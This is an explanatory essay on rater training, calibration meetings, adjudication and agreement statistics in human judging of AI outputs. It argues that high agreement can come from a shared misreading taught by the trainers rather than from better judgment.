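# Rater training, calibration meetings and adjudication in judging AI outputs: better judgment or manufactured agreement

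## How raters of AI outputs are prepared and how their agreement is measured

AI companies, researchers and auditors employ raters, also called annotators, coders or labelers, to read AI systems' answers and judge whether each one meets a standard, a text that says how the system should behave. Many standards leave much unspecified. In *Claude's constitution*, the January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and concedes that this gives up some predictability and "evaluability". Searching for a phrase can't show whether an answer meets such a standard, so someone has to read the answer and decide.

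Two raters who read the same standard often judge the same output differently. Organizers therefore prepare raters in several steps, most of which tend to raise agreement, which is how often raters give the same label to the same item. Higher agreement is good if the raters have become better judges, but much less so if they have only learned to answer as their trainers would. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about how the preparation works and what the agreement figures measure.

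### From guidelines to gold labels

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, used a fairly typical procedure and published the manual for it. They built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) for goal displacement, their term for answers that offer warmth and reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. The two of them scored 4,134 answers from 18 AI models on three scales, each from 0 to 3. Goal fidelity is how far the answer advances what the user wanted, feasibility acknowledgment is how well it deals with a fact that makes the user's plan unworkable, and displacement severity is how far comfort has replaced substance.

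Preparation starts with written guidelines, which give raters instructions, definitions and worked examples for applying the standard. For displacement severity, Ariel and Laban ask raters to mentally delete every purely emotional sentence and judge what remains. A solid answer scores 0 or 1, a thin one 2, and almost nothing 3. They also provide nine scored examples. In one, a 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings asks whether that is on track, and the reply spends about 40 percent of its length on comfort before it gives benchmarks and concrete steps. The reply gets full marks for goal fidelity. Ariel and Laban place its displacement score on the border between 1 and 2 and settle on 2. Under their own tie-breaking rule, a rater who hesitates between neighboring scores takes the lower one, which here would be 1, so raters learn something from the example that they would not have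 learned from the rules alone.

The next steps are screening and training, and Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) describe the usual forms in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. Organizers who hire through online platforms often admit only workers with enough accepted jobs, or set a qualification test on sample items. In training, they go through the guidelines with the raters and clarify anything confusing. Ariel and Laban had written the guidelines themselves and had nobody to train for the main scoring, but they recruited two outsiders through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to see whether strangers could use the scales. The outsiders received the scoring definitions and worked examples, took a comprehension check, and scored 191 of the answers.

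In this protocol, both raters start with a trial round in which they score the same ten answers without conferring. They then hold a calibration meeting, a session in which raters compare labels on the same items and settle how to read the guidelines. They discuss every gap of two points or more, agree on how to interpret recurring ambiguities, and look for habits such as scoring displacement too low. The manual's list of eight common rater errors came out of calibration rounds.

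In the main rating, the raters work alone again, in batches of at most 20 answers and no more than 60 answers a day. They score the three scales in a fixed order, do not change earlier scores, and write a reason for every 0 and every 3. They may not discuss scores during this phase because, as Ariel and Laban warn, coordination would invalidate the agreement calculation. First-round labels are the labels that raters give independently, before any discussion or correction of those items.

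Adjudication turns conflicting labels into one. Here, raters adjudicate when their scores differ by two points or more on any scale, and leave one-point gaps as they are. Both raters reread the background to the question, exchange scores and written reasons, and agree on a final score, which may be one that neither gave at first. Other projects leave the decision to an expert or a majority vote. The result is a gold label, which the organizers treat as correct and can use as an answer key, for instance to score new raters or test an automated judge. For their headline rates, Ariel and Laban average the two raters' severity scores instead of using gold labels, and count an answer as displaced if the average is 2 or more.

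### Raw agreement and kappa

Ariel and Laban set a target kappa of at least 0.70 on each scale. A simpler measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between projects, because some matches are luck. Two people who guess evenly between two labels will match half the time, and between three labels a third of the time.

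Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of these measures in language research, gives an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

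| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters match on 70 of the 100 utterances (20 + 50), so raw agreement is 0.70. Rater A used "statement" 30 percent of the time and rater B 40 percent, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of cases, and both choose "request" in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers often quote cut-offs, such as 0.8 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, but Klie and colleagues point out that these have no theoretical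 foundation.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts several measures related to kappa by the kind of label they suit. Fleiss' kappa works with more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. Ariel and Laban use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In their version, a three-point gap counts nine times as heavily as a one-point gap.

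### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. This happens when nearly all items get the same label, as they will if a model mostly meets the standard. Suppose each of two raters fails 5 answers in 100 and passes the rest. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so a raw agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

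Or suppose that each rater fails five of 100 answers, and two of these are the same for both raters. They disagree on six answers, so raw agreement is 94 percent. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is hardly better than the 0.35 in the table above, where the raters disagreed on 30 items out of 100.

Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is deserved, though some researchers regard it as a paradox and a defect of the measure. Artstein and Poesio seem right where the rare label is the one that matters. When a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave (here two out of five). Agreement on passes is of little use to an auditor looking for violations, because two raters who passed nearly everything without reading it would have high raw agreement and detect nothing.

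Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, stays high in such cases, so the choice between it and kappa can change how much raters appear to agree. In Ariel and Laban's data, both raters gave a severity score of 2 or more to 7.2 percent of answers, and at least one did so for 15.5 percent. They therefore disagreed on 8.3 percent, which puts raw agreement on the yes-or-no question of displacement at about 92 percent. Ariel and Laban report an AC1 of 0.90 for that question, while Cohen's kappa, calculated from those percentages, is about 0.59. Their weighted kappa on the full four-point scale is 0.76, which meets the target. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would probably not realize that the raters agreed on fewer than half of the answers that either of them considered displaced.

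### Reliability and validity

Klaus Krippendorff, the methodologist after whom alpha takes its name, separates three kinds of reliability. Stability means that one rater labels the same items the same way on a second occasion. Replicability means that different raters, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard, in practice usually a set of gold labels. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks evidence of replicability above evidence of stability and below evidence of accuracy. He still recommends replicability as the thing to measure, since a trusted standard is rarely available, and with one in hand there would be little left to label. (Where the gold labels come from adjudicators, accuracy is in effect agreement with the adjudicators.)

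Agreement between two raters is evidence of replicability only under certain conditions. Krippendorff asks that raters work separately, follow identical written instructions "and only these", and receive only training that other teams could repeat. Discussion among raters and undocumented training violate these conditions and can inflate the measured agreement.

Ariel and Laban put more weight on the outside raters from Prolific than on their own agreement, because two people who wrote the scales together will agree, they say, "almost by construction". On displacement severity, the two outsiders reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 with each other, and their averaged scores reached 0.82 against Ariel and Laban's scores. Ariel and Laban also reached 0.82 with each other on the same 191 answers. Averaging raises the outsiders' figure somewhat because it smooths out individual slips. Even so, the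 outsiders evidently learned most of Ariel and Laban's reading of the scale from written materials, which is much better evidence of replicability than the pair's agreement with each other.

Agreement between raters does not show that their labels are valid, that is, that the labels record what the standard is about. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice, agree completely, and both be wrong. Under Ariel and Laban's guidelines, an answer whose only practical content is "see a professional" scores 1 out of 3 on goal fidelity, except in emergencies. In one worked example, a person asks what could be causing three days of chest pain that is worse when lying down. The reply urges them to see a doctor or go to urgent care as soon as possible. Ariel and Laban score it 1 because it ignores the detail about lying down, which narrows the possible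 causes. If a rater gave that reply a 1 every time, other raters working separately from the same guidelines did too, and the 1 matched the answer key, then stability, replicability and accuracy would all be perfect. Someone might still hold that prompt medical care was most of what this person needed, and measuring agreement could not settle that dispute.

### What dataset papers report

Published papers often give too little information for readers to tell what an agreement figure means. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, taken from a November 2022 version of a public catalog. Of these, 314 used human annotators to label, write or check the data. Only 52 percent of those 314 papers reported any measure of agreement, and about half of those gave the number without interpreting it. A few authors described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

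Small samples are a further weakness. When researchers computed agreement on a subset of their data, the median subset was 200 items. Klie and colleagues recommend about 500 items, more than twice as many as Ariel and Laban's outsiders scored, to estimate an expected agreement of 0.8 to within 0.05. They found no paper that gave a confidence interval for its agreement figure.

Reporting on adjudication was similarly patchy. For 46 percent of the labeling datasets, the method of combining several labels into one was either missing or unclear. Another 34 percent used majority voting, and 14 percent had skilled raters or experts decide by hand. Only 18 percent of the papers with human involvement mentioned training the raters, and 22 percent mentioned a pilot study. When a paper in this literature reports a kappa of 0.8, readers often cannot tell whether the raters were trained beforehand.

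These counts cover only what the papers mention, so more than 18 percent probably used training. The first author alone coded all 591 papers, with repeated checks but no second rater, so the survey has no agreement figure for its own labels. The sample also leans toward popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues consider their picture of the field optimistic.

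## Two explanations for a rise in agreement

Suppose the kappa for a team of raters rises from 0.38 to 0.73 after training. The training may have worked, but agreement could have risen just as much if the trainers had taught everyone the same mistake. Researchers usually take high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results, as James does, and low agreement as a sign of vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. They would therefore probably conclude that the training worked.

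A label depends on what the standard requires, how the team interprets it, and the rater's own errors. These errors include slips, such as skimming a long answer, and misreadings that nobody else on the team shares. The team's interpretation often comes from the people who write the guidelines, run the training or adjudicate, in which case it is the trainers' interpretation. Where the team's interpretation differs from the standard, raters who learned it make the same mistakes, called shared errors.

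Training can raise agreement by making raters more careful or by replacing their separate readings of the standard with a shared one. Take 100 borderline answers on which raters split evenly between pass and fail. Two raters who judge them independently will match on about 50. If trainers teach everyone to pass such answers, or teach everyone to fail them, the two will match on all 100. If the standard in fact forbids these answers, teaching raters to pass them lowers accuracy from 50 percent to zero, while teaching raters to fail them raises it to 100 percent. Most training probably both reduces individual error and strengthens a shared reading.

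### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers violate the standard, and five raters judge every answer. Before training, each rater misjudges 15 percent of the violations and 15 percent of the acceptable answers, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Each rater marks 29 percent of answers as violations (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15), so the agreement expected by chance is 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.588 and kappa is 0.38. The majority vote is right when at least three of the five raters are right, which happens 97 percent of the time.

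The trainers then teach the raters that half of the violations are acceptable. The raters adopt this interpretation, and training cuts their individual error in applying it to 3 percent. Raw agreement rises to 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942. Each rater marks 12.4 percent of answers as failing (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.03), so the agreement expected by chance is 0.783 and kappa is 0.73.

A single rater is right on 97 percent of the 900 answers that the trainers interpreted correctly. On the other 100, the rater gives the right label only by slipping, which happens 3 percent of the time, so the rater's overall accuracy is 87.6 percent. The majority almost always reproduces the trainers' interpretation, so it is right on nearly all of the 900 and wrong on nearly all of the 100. The table also includes a team whose training achieves the same 3 percent error without the misreading.

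| | Before training | After training, correct reading | After training, half of violations misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 74.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 85% | 97% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97.3% | 99.97% | 90.0% |
| Violations the majority finds, of 200 | 195 | 200 | 100 |
| Violation rate the majority reports | 21.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

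Raw agreement is identical in the two trained teams. Kappa is a little lower in the team with the misreading, but only because that team fails fewer answers. An organizer who saw a kappa of 0.73 would have no reason to suspect that the team was missing half of the violations.

Checking individual raters against the truth might not reveal the problem either, since their accuracy went up slightly. It was the majority vote that became less accurate. Before training, the raters made many mistakes, but different ones, so the vote cancelled most of them. It can't cancel a mistake that all five make. Checking only the failed answers would be even less likely to reveal the problem, because nearly every answer that the trained panel fails is a real violation.

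Training that taught raters to accept fewer than half of the violations would do less harm. With these error rates, the majority label becomes less accurate than before once training teaches raters to accept more than about 13 percent of violations. If a project collects only one label per answer, training improves overall accuracy until that share reaches about 64 percent. But overall accuracy gives little weight to missed violations here, because four-fifths of the answers are acceptable. When training teaches raters to accept half of the violations, a single rater's overall accuracy improves even though the share of violations missed rises from 15 percent to 50 percent.

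### The effective number of raters

The cost of shared errors can also be put as a number of raters. If n raters have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The correlation r is 0 if one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the example, r is 0 before training, so the effective number of raters is five. After the training with the misreading, r is 0.73 and the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.73), or about 1.3. Here r equals kappa only by coincidence, since kappa compares labels and r compares errors. Hiring more raters and giving them the same training would barely help, because the effective number stays below 1/r, or about 1.4, however many there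 are.

Shared errors among human advisers have the same effect. Adding experts makes their combined advice more accurate, but *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that each new expert adds less the more the experts' judgments correlate. Recent measurements come mostly from panels of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

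Kohli also estimates that ten human raters on such tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This suggests that the example was wrong to treat untrained raters as fully independent. Even the human estimate is probably too high, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer, so errors that most of them made were not counted.

Teams that calculate r from their own gold labels run into the same problem. In the example, gold labels from the trainers would contain the trainers' misreading. Measured against those labels, each rater would have an independent error rate of 3 percent, r would be 0, and the formula would give an effective number of five. The calculation is informative only if the correct labels come from outside the team.

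A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and they warn that this figure does not predict how often a majority will be right. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority was right on 93.3 percent of 400 test comparisons. A mixed panel of eleven models, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, was right on 91.5 percent.

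The three models made few errors but tended to make them on the same items. Good training could have a similar effect on people. If it removes careless slips and leaves mainly the mistakes everyone makes on hard items, r will rise even though every rater has improved.

When the effective number is low, many votes provide less statistical certainty than they seem to. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that counts each item once. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference between two sets of answers. An auditor who reports 5,000 votes on 1,000 answers as 5,000 observations repeats the error in the first test.

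### Rules that raters learn but nobody writes down

The worked example shows that training could produce agreement on a wrong reading, but not that it ever does. In *Coder training: Theoretical training or practical socialization?*, Hak and Bernts (1996) examined fragments of a transcript from an actual training in which people learned to code answers to open-ended questions. The trainers taught the written instructions, but they also socialized the coders into practical rules that the instructions neither contained nor justified.

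Hak and Bernts conclude that a gain in agreement may be a training artifact, meaning that the training process produced it without support from the written instructions. Researchers have to make it plausible in each case that their coding produced valid data. Fragments of a transcript can establish that such artifacts occur, but not how common they are or how much agreement they add.

A new rater may reveal unwritten rules that the other raters share. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two returning ones for a third round of labeling online messages for stigma. Raw agreement in that round fell to 39 percent. The new rater found stigma in 66.7 percent of the items, while the returning raters found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. The returning raters may have developed a common threshold that the guidelines did not convey, or the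 new rater may have been a poor one. With only one newcomer, it is hard to tell. The team revised its guidelines after discussing and adjudicating disagreements, so it apparently thought the guidelines were part of the problem.

According to Krippendorff, several practices yield "deceptively higher" agreement: undocumented training and discussion among raters, settling uncertainties through consensus, and choosing raters who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the study's outcome. All of these give raters a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the written text. Another team with only the text would not have that reason and might not agree.

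Artstein and Poesio add the common habit of extending the instructions during labeling. They also warn that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know what the research is for. They consider data unusable for measuring reproducibility if raters discuss their judgments and decide by majority, or consult each other about problems the instructions did not cover.

Two raters who talk through a difficult answer may well notice something that each had missed and settle on a better label. But their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the instructions would lead other people to that label. A team that wants both good labels and a meaningful agreement figure can calculate agreement from the labels raters assign before any discussion.

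### Circularity among experts

Stefan Riezler's *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (2014) describes a deeper version of the problem, which he takes from the philosophy of science. Testing the law of the lever on children balanced on a seesaw requires knowing their weights. If the only available scale is a beam balance, which itself works by the law of the lever, the test presupposes what it is meant to check. A spring scale would solve the problem because it relies on a different theory.

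Riezler argues that language researchers can reason in the same circle. Experts label data using shared, unwritten knowledge. They then use that knowledge to choose which features of a text a program should consider, and they test the program against their own labels. If the program does well, that indicates the experts applied their knowledge consistently, "but not more".

Judging AI answers becomes circular in this way if one group writes the guidelines, trains the raters, produces the gold labels and then scores the raters against them. A high score means that the raters learned what the group taught. Riezler proposes using raters from outside the field who work from explicit instructions, so that researchers have to explain the task without relying on what colleagues already know. He suggests that good agreement among such raters could test whether the task is grounded in something outside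 the experts' own theory. He also notes the irony that the highest agreement seems to come from experts and intensively trained raters, whose agreement is the least useful for this test.

An outsider's label is not automatically better, however. Someone without medical training might overlook a dangerous drug interaction that every physician on a panel would catch. The physicians' shared knowledge is then a reason to trust their labels, but their agreement adds little further reason. Evidence of another kind, such as what happened to patients, would add more. Riezler's other remedy is similarly to judge a system by its effect on something external, such as how well people perform a task with its help.

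### When there is more than one defensible label

The discussion so far assumes that every answer either violates the standard or does not. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) disputes this assumption for many texts. A text may contain too little information to settle its meaning, or it may carry several meanings at once. Sometimes the meaning is clear but two categories fit it equally well. In such cases, raters disagree because of the text itself, and the disagreement should recur with other raters.

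The usual response to disagreement is to narrow the instructions until raters agree. Baden and colleagues object that this can misrepresent the text and so raise reliability "at the cost of validity". If a chatbot's reply to a grieving user could reasonably strike people as either warm or evasive, a rule that all such replies count as warm would raise agreement but hide the raters' most useful finding, that the reply can be read both ways. Unlike in the worked example, the trainers' interpretation need not be wrong. The harm is that the data no longer show the other defensible readings.

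### The authority of the standard's author

The arguments above depend on the standard having a meaning apart from what the trainers say it means, which is questionable in many projects. A company that writes rules for its own AI system is surely entitled to say what it meant by them. Suppose the rules forbid "preachy" answers, and the company explains that one sentence of moral advice is fine but a paragraph is too much. A rater who still fails answers for a single sentence is not applying the company's standard. Training is meant to prevent this, at least in projects that researchers call prescriptive, where raters apply one fixed reading of the rules, unlike descriptive ones, where they give their own.

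This reply changes the result of the worked example. The trainers taught that 100 of the 200 supposed violations were acceptable. If the trainers speak for the author of the standard, and the author decides what counts as a violation, those 100 answers were never violations and the true violation rate is 10 percent. A single trained rater is then right 97 percent of the time, up from 78 percent before training, and the majority improves from 88 percent to almost 100. The raters' labels are the same as in the original calculation, so whether the training failed or succeeded depends on who decides what counts as a violation.

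Untrained raters are not neutral either. Where the standard is vague, they fill the gaps with their own assumptions, which can be arbitrary or prejudiced. Baden and colleagues have doubts about forced agreement, but they accept that researchers have to supply definitions, rules of interpretation and a perspective to read from, because texts leave too much open for raters to classify them consistently without these. Consistency also has a value of its own. If two AI systems give equally preachy answers, it would be unfair to fail one and pass the other because they happened to get different raters.

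The reply seems right that convergence on one reading is not a defect in itself, but it only defends trainers who have the authority to interpret the rules. A contractor that trains raters for a company, or a senior rater who settles disputes, may have no more authority to do so than the raters do. Publishing a standard also limits its author's authority to interpret it. If a company announces that its chatbot will never recommend a product without disclosing a sponsorship, customers will rely on the ordinary meaning of those words. The company can announce an exception for its own products, but if it teaches the exception only to its raters, its published compliance rate will measure compliance with a rule that customers haven't seen.

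### What makes convergence legitimate

When raters converge on an authority's reading, their agreement is easiest to defend if the reading is written down, people can challenge it, and others can reproduce it from the text.

Writing down how raters should interpret the standard lets anyone who sees the results know which standard they applied. Rules that the standard doesn't support, the kind Hak and Bernts worried about, are also much easier to notice on paper than in a trainer's passing remark. Besides general definitions, the written version should include exceptions and borderline decisions, which often determine what the standard means in practice.

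Challenges are useful only if a rater who thinks the reading contradicts the standard can say so, and someone other than the trainer who taught that reading should decide. In the worked example, some raters might well have noticed that the 100 answers looked like violations. If their only options were to conform or lose accuracy points, nobody would have learned of their doubts. Outsiders also need a way to challenge the reading, particularly the people the standard is supposed to protect.

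A team can check reproducibility by giving new raters only the text, much as Ariel and Laban did. If these raters produce the same labels, people can reach the same reading from the text without attending the training. Comparing teams that trained separately is one of the main ways to tell the two explanations apart.

A reading that meets all of these conditions may still be a poor account of what the standard is about. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), three outside raters judged, among other things, whether an AI model's repair in a conversation was "principled" or a "capitulation". Agreement in a pilot fell short of the 0.7 target. The researchers then required a quotation for every "principled" label, told raters to choose "capitulation" when the basis was ambiguous, and added a category for mixed cases that leaned toward capitulation. Kappa for this judgment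 was 0.74 on one model and 0.72 on another.

The rules were written down and fixed before the main labeling, and another team could follow them. They also shift doubtful cases toward "capitulation", whatever actually happened in them. The paper acknowledges that the rules make "principled" labels harder to give, but it describes the measured rate of capitulation as a lower bound. Counting doubtful cases as capitulation should raise the rate, making it closer to an upper bound. A reader could not tell from the kappa alone that the rules had affected the rate.

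Checking decisions against the written rules gives different results from checking them against other people's labels. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) did both for an AI model's decisions on past moderation cases from Reddit. About 80 percent of the decisions that the human labels counted as missed violations were defensible under the written policy. In roughly 6 percent of cases, the model and the human label agreed on a decision that the policy did not support. Checking against the rules can reveal that a team has drifted from them, but it can't show that the rules capture what matters.

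That requires evidence from outside the labeling process. One option is to test convergent validity, which means checking whether the labels correlate with other valid labels of related concepts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes this as nearly impossible for most existing datasets, because their creators rarely establish first that the labels cover the intended concept, and many guidelines are incomplete or missing.

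Legitimate convergence also does not turn one opinion into several. Suppose a company teaches five raters its reading of a disputed rule, and all five pass an answer that depends on that reading. Their labels are good evidence that the answer meets the rule as the company understands it, but they add hardly any evidence that the company understands the rule correctly. Presenting their unanimity as the verdict of five independent judges would be manufactured consensus, even if the company's reading were right.

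## Written guidelines and worked examples

Written guidelines can raise agreement before any training, because they settle questions that raters would otherwise decide separately. If a standard forbids overconfident answers, for example, raters will differ over what counts as overconfident. The guidelines might define it as stating something without qualification when experts dispute it. They might also limit the rule to claims that affect a decision the user has to make, require raters to pass an answer if they can't tell whether experts disagree, and include a few scored answers for comparison.

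Taking a choice away from raters doesn't always improve their judgments. If half of the doubtful answers are overconfident, raters who pass them all will agree completely but label no more of them correctly than they would by guessing.

Default rules also bias results. Ariel and Laban tell hesitant raters to give the lower score on all three scales. This favors the AI model on displacement severity, where a lower score is better, and penalizes it on goal fidelity, where a lower score is worse, but these effects don't show up in agreement figures.

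### Detailed guidelines against a short definition

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of written guidelines alone in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers took the posts from an older dataset, choosing only those on which its three annotators had split two to one.

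One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was asked to ignore what other people might think. The other two groups judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The researchers asked one of these groups to set personal feelings aside and gave it a link to detailed guidelines. The other, a control group, had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one.

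| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria question and short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The experiment's control group had a definition of hate speech to apply, but its members agreed no better than people giving their personal opinions. The same posts also tended to divide both groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. This makes sense because the short definition leaves each rater to decide what "abusive" means. Many AI standards consist of sentences about as specific as that definition.

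The gain of almost 0.6 is probably larger than most projects would see, because the researchers chose posts that had already divided people. The experiment also tested the detailed guidelines' definitions, defaults and examples together with the request to set feelings aside, so it can't separate their effects. But these raters had no trainer and no meeting, so the text is the only plausible cause of the difference.

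The experiment shows that written instructions can get raters to apply the same belief about hate speech. The researchers measured how often raters agreed with each other and had no independent record of which posts were hateful, so the results can't show that the belief is right.

### Descriptive and prescriptive projects

Röttger and colleagues introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive projects, and they want every dataset creator to choose one in advance. The labels from a descriptive project work like a detailed survey of raters' own views, while the guidelines of a prescriptive project set out one belief for all raters to apply. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs a descriptive project, and a social media company that has to enforce its content policy needs a prescriptive one.

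The same kappa means different things in prescriptive and descriptive projects. In a prescriptive project, a kappa of 0.20 is a problem, and the organizers should find out whether raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may accurately show that people disagree, and Röttger and colleagues think agreement statistics can at best measure how subjective such a task is.

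Many projects fall between the two. Röttger and colleagues place the dataset that supplied their 200 posts here, because its creators gave raters a definition that depended partly on subjective judgments, such as what a post's author seemed to intend. Labels collected this way are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

An auditor asks a prescriptive question when checking whether a chatbot follows its developer's policy, and a descriptive one when checking whether users find it condescending. Prescriptive guidelines let outsiders read the belief behind the labels and object to it, but only if someone publishes them. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's 300 pages of moderation guidelines became public in 2021 only through a whistleblower. Whether the people who wrote the guidelines had the authority to set that belief is a separate question,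 as the previous section explained.

Even very long guidelines don't settle every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation, so raters have to use personal judgment. They therefore recommend a varied group of raters even in prescriptive projects, where the choice of raters might seem not to matter.

### Recent work on AI outputs and AI raters

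Ariel and Laban's study is closer to current practice than Röttger's experiment, which is several years old and concerned short social media posts. Their two outside raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.89 with each other on both goal fidelity and feasibility acknowledgment, but 0.79 on displacement severity. To score severity, raters had to imagine the answer without its comforting sentences, which is perhaps harder to do consistently. When Ariel and Laban replaced their own scores with the outsiders', the four groups of AI models they had compared stayed in the same order, apart from a tie. However, no outsiders scored the answers without the guidelines, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from the guidelines.

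Researchers can test the effect of guidelines more easily when the rater is an AI model, because they can run the same model with and without them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared a minimal instruction with the full guidelines that human annotators had used, and the full guidelines substantially improved performance for every model and dataset. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), both tested models became worse at marking passages in a text when the detailed guidelines were removed. Such studies usually measure performance by agreement with reference labels, so the gains show that written guidelines convey the interpretation behind those labels, whether or not that interpretation is correct.

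Using AI raters can also reveal what guidelines leave out. Human raters can learn from a trainer's corrections without anyone writing them down, but an AI model needs those corrections in its instructions. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study on labeling disease names, goes further, arguing that the need for training is a sign of deficient guidelines and that whatever trainers teach belongs in a revised version. This seems right about rules and exceptions, but people may still need practice to apply even a complete set of rules.

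### What worked examples teach

Worked examples are common in projects that judge AI outputs, but researchers seldom test their effect separately. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 raters scored AI-generated explanations with diagrams on seven dimensions. Before scoring, they saw one good and one bad explanation for each dimension, discussed borderline cases together, and received more feedback if they agreed too little with the group. Any of these steps could have raised their agreement.

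An older experiment on images did isolate the effect of examples. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021, *In Search of Ambiguity*) asked Mechanical Turk workers simple questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" The 40 images included dogs, wolves, cartoons, statues and toys. Acting as the clients, the researchers invented two incompatible intentions for each question but kept its wording the same. In one version of the dog question only real dogs counted, while in the other the client wanted to train a system to avoid animals, so wolves and foxes counted as well.

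Workers saw the question with no examples, with randomly chosen examples, or with ambiguous examples that the client had marked as yes or no. The ambiguous examples were shown as pictures, as short labels for the concept (such as "toy dog"), or as both. Nine workers completed each version. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the client's intention, and the last column averages it across all six combinations of question and intention.

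| Examples shown | Only dogs count | Wolves and foxes also count | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Random | 83.0% | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous, pictures only | 88.0% | 89.5% | 85.8% |
| Ambiguous, concept labels only | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Ambiguous, pictures and labels | 91.4% | 87.0% | 88.6% |

Examples helped most when they showed cases that workers would otherwise have found unclear. Random examples helped less, and slightly lowered accuracy when the client wanted wolves and foxes included. Workers could also extend an example to cases they had not seen. In that task, they learned from a robot dog marked "no" that stuffed toys didn't count either. They labeled 22 percent of the stuffed toys as the client wanted without examples, and between 89 and 100 percent with ambiguous examples.

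The concept labels produced 91.0 percent accuracy under both intentions. The examples taught one group that a wolf counts as a dog and the other that it doesn't, about equally well overall. A rise in agreement after raters study worked examples is therefore very weak evidence that the examples were scored correctly. If the people writing a rating manual misjudge a borderline answer and include it as an example, raters will probably learn the mistake and apply it to similar answers.

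Leaving examples out doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Pradhan and colleagues found several concepts on which most workers agreed but were wrong about what the client wanted. In two of the tasks, with random examples, the majority of nine workers chose the wrong answer for more than half of the ambiguous images. The workers made the same mistakes because they brought the same ordinary assumptions to the task, not because of training.

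### When raters copy the surface of an example

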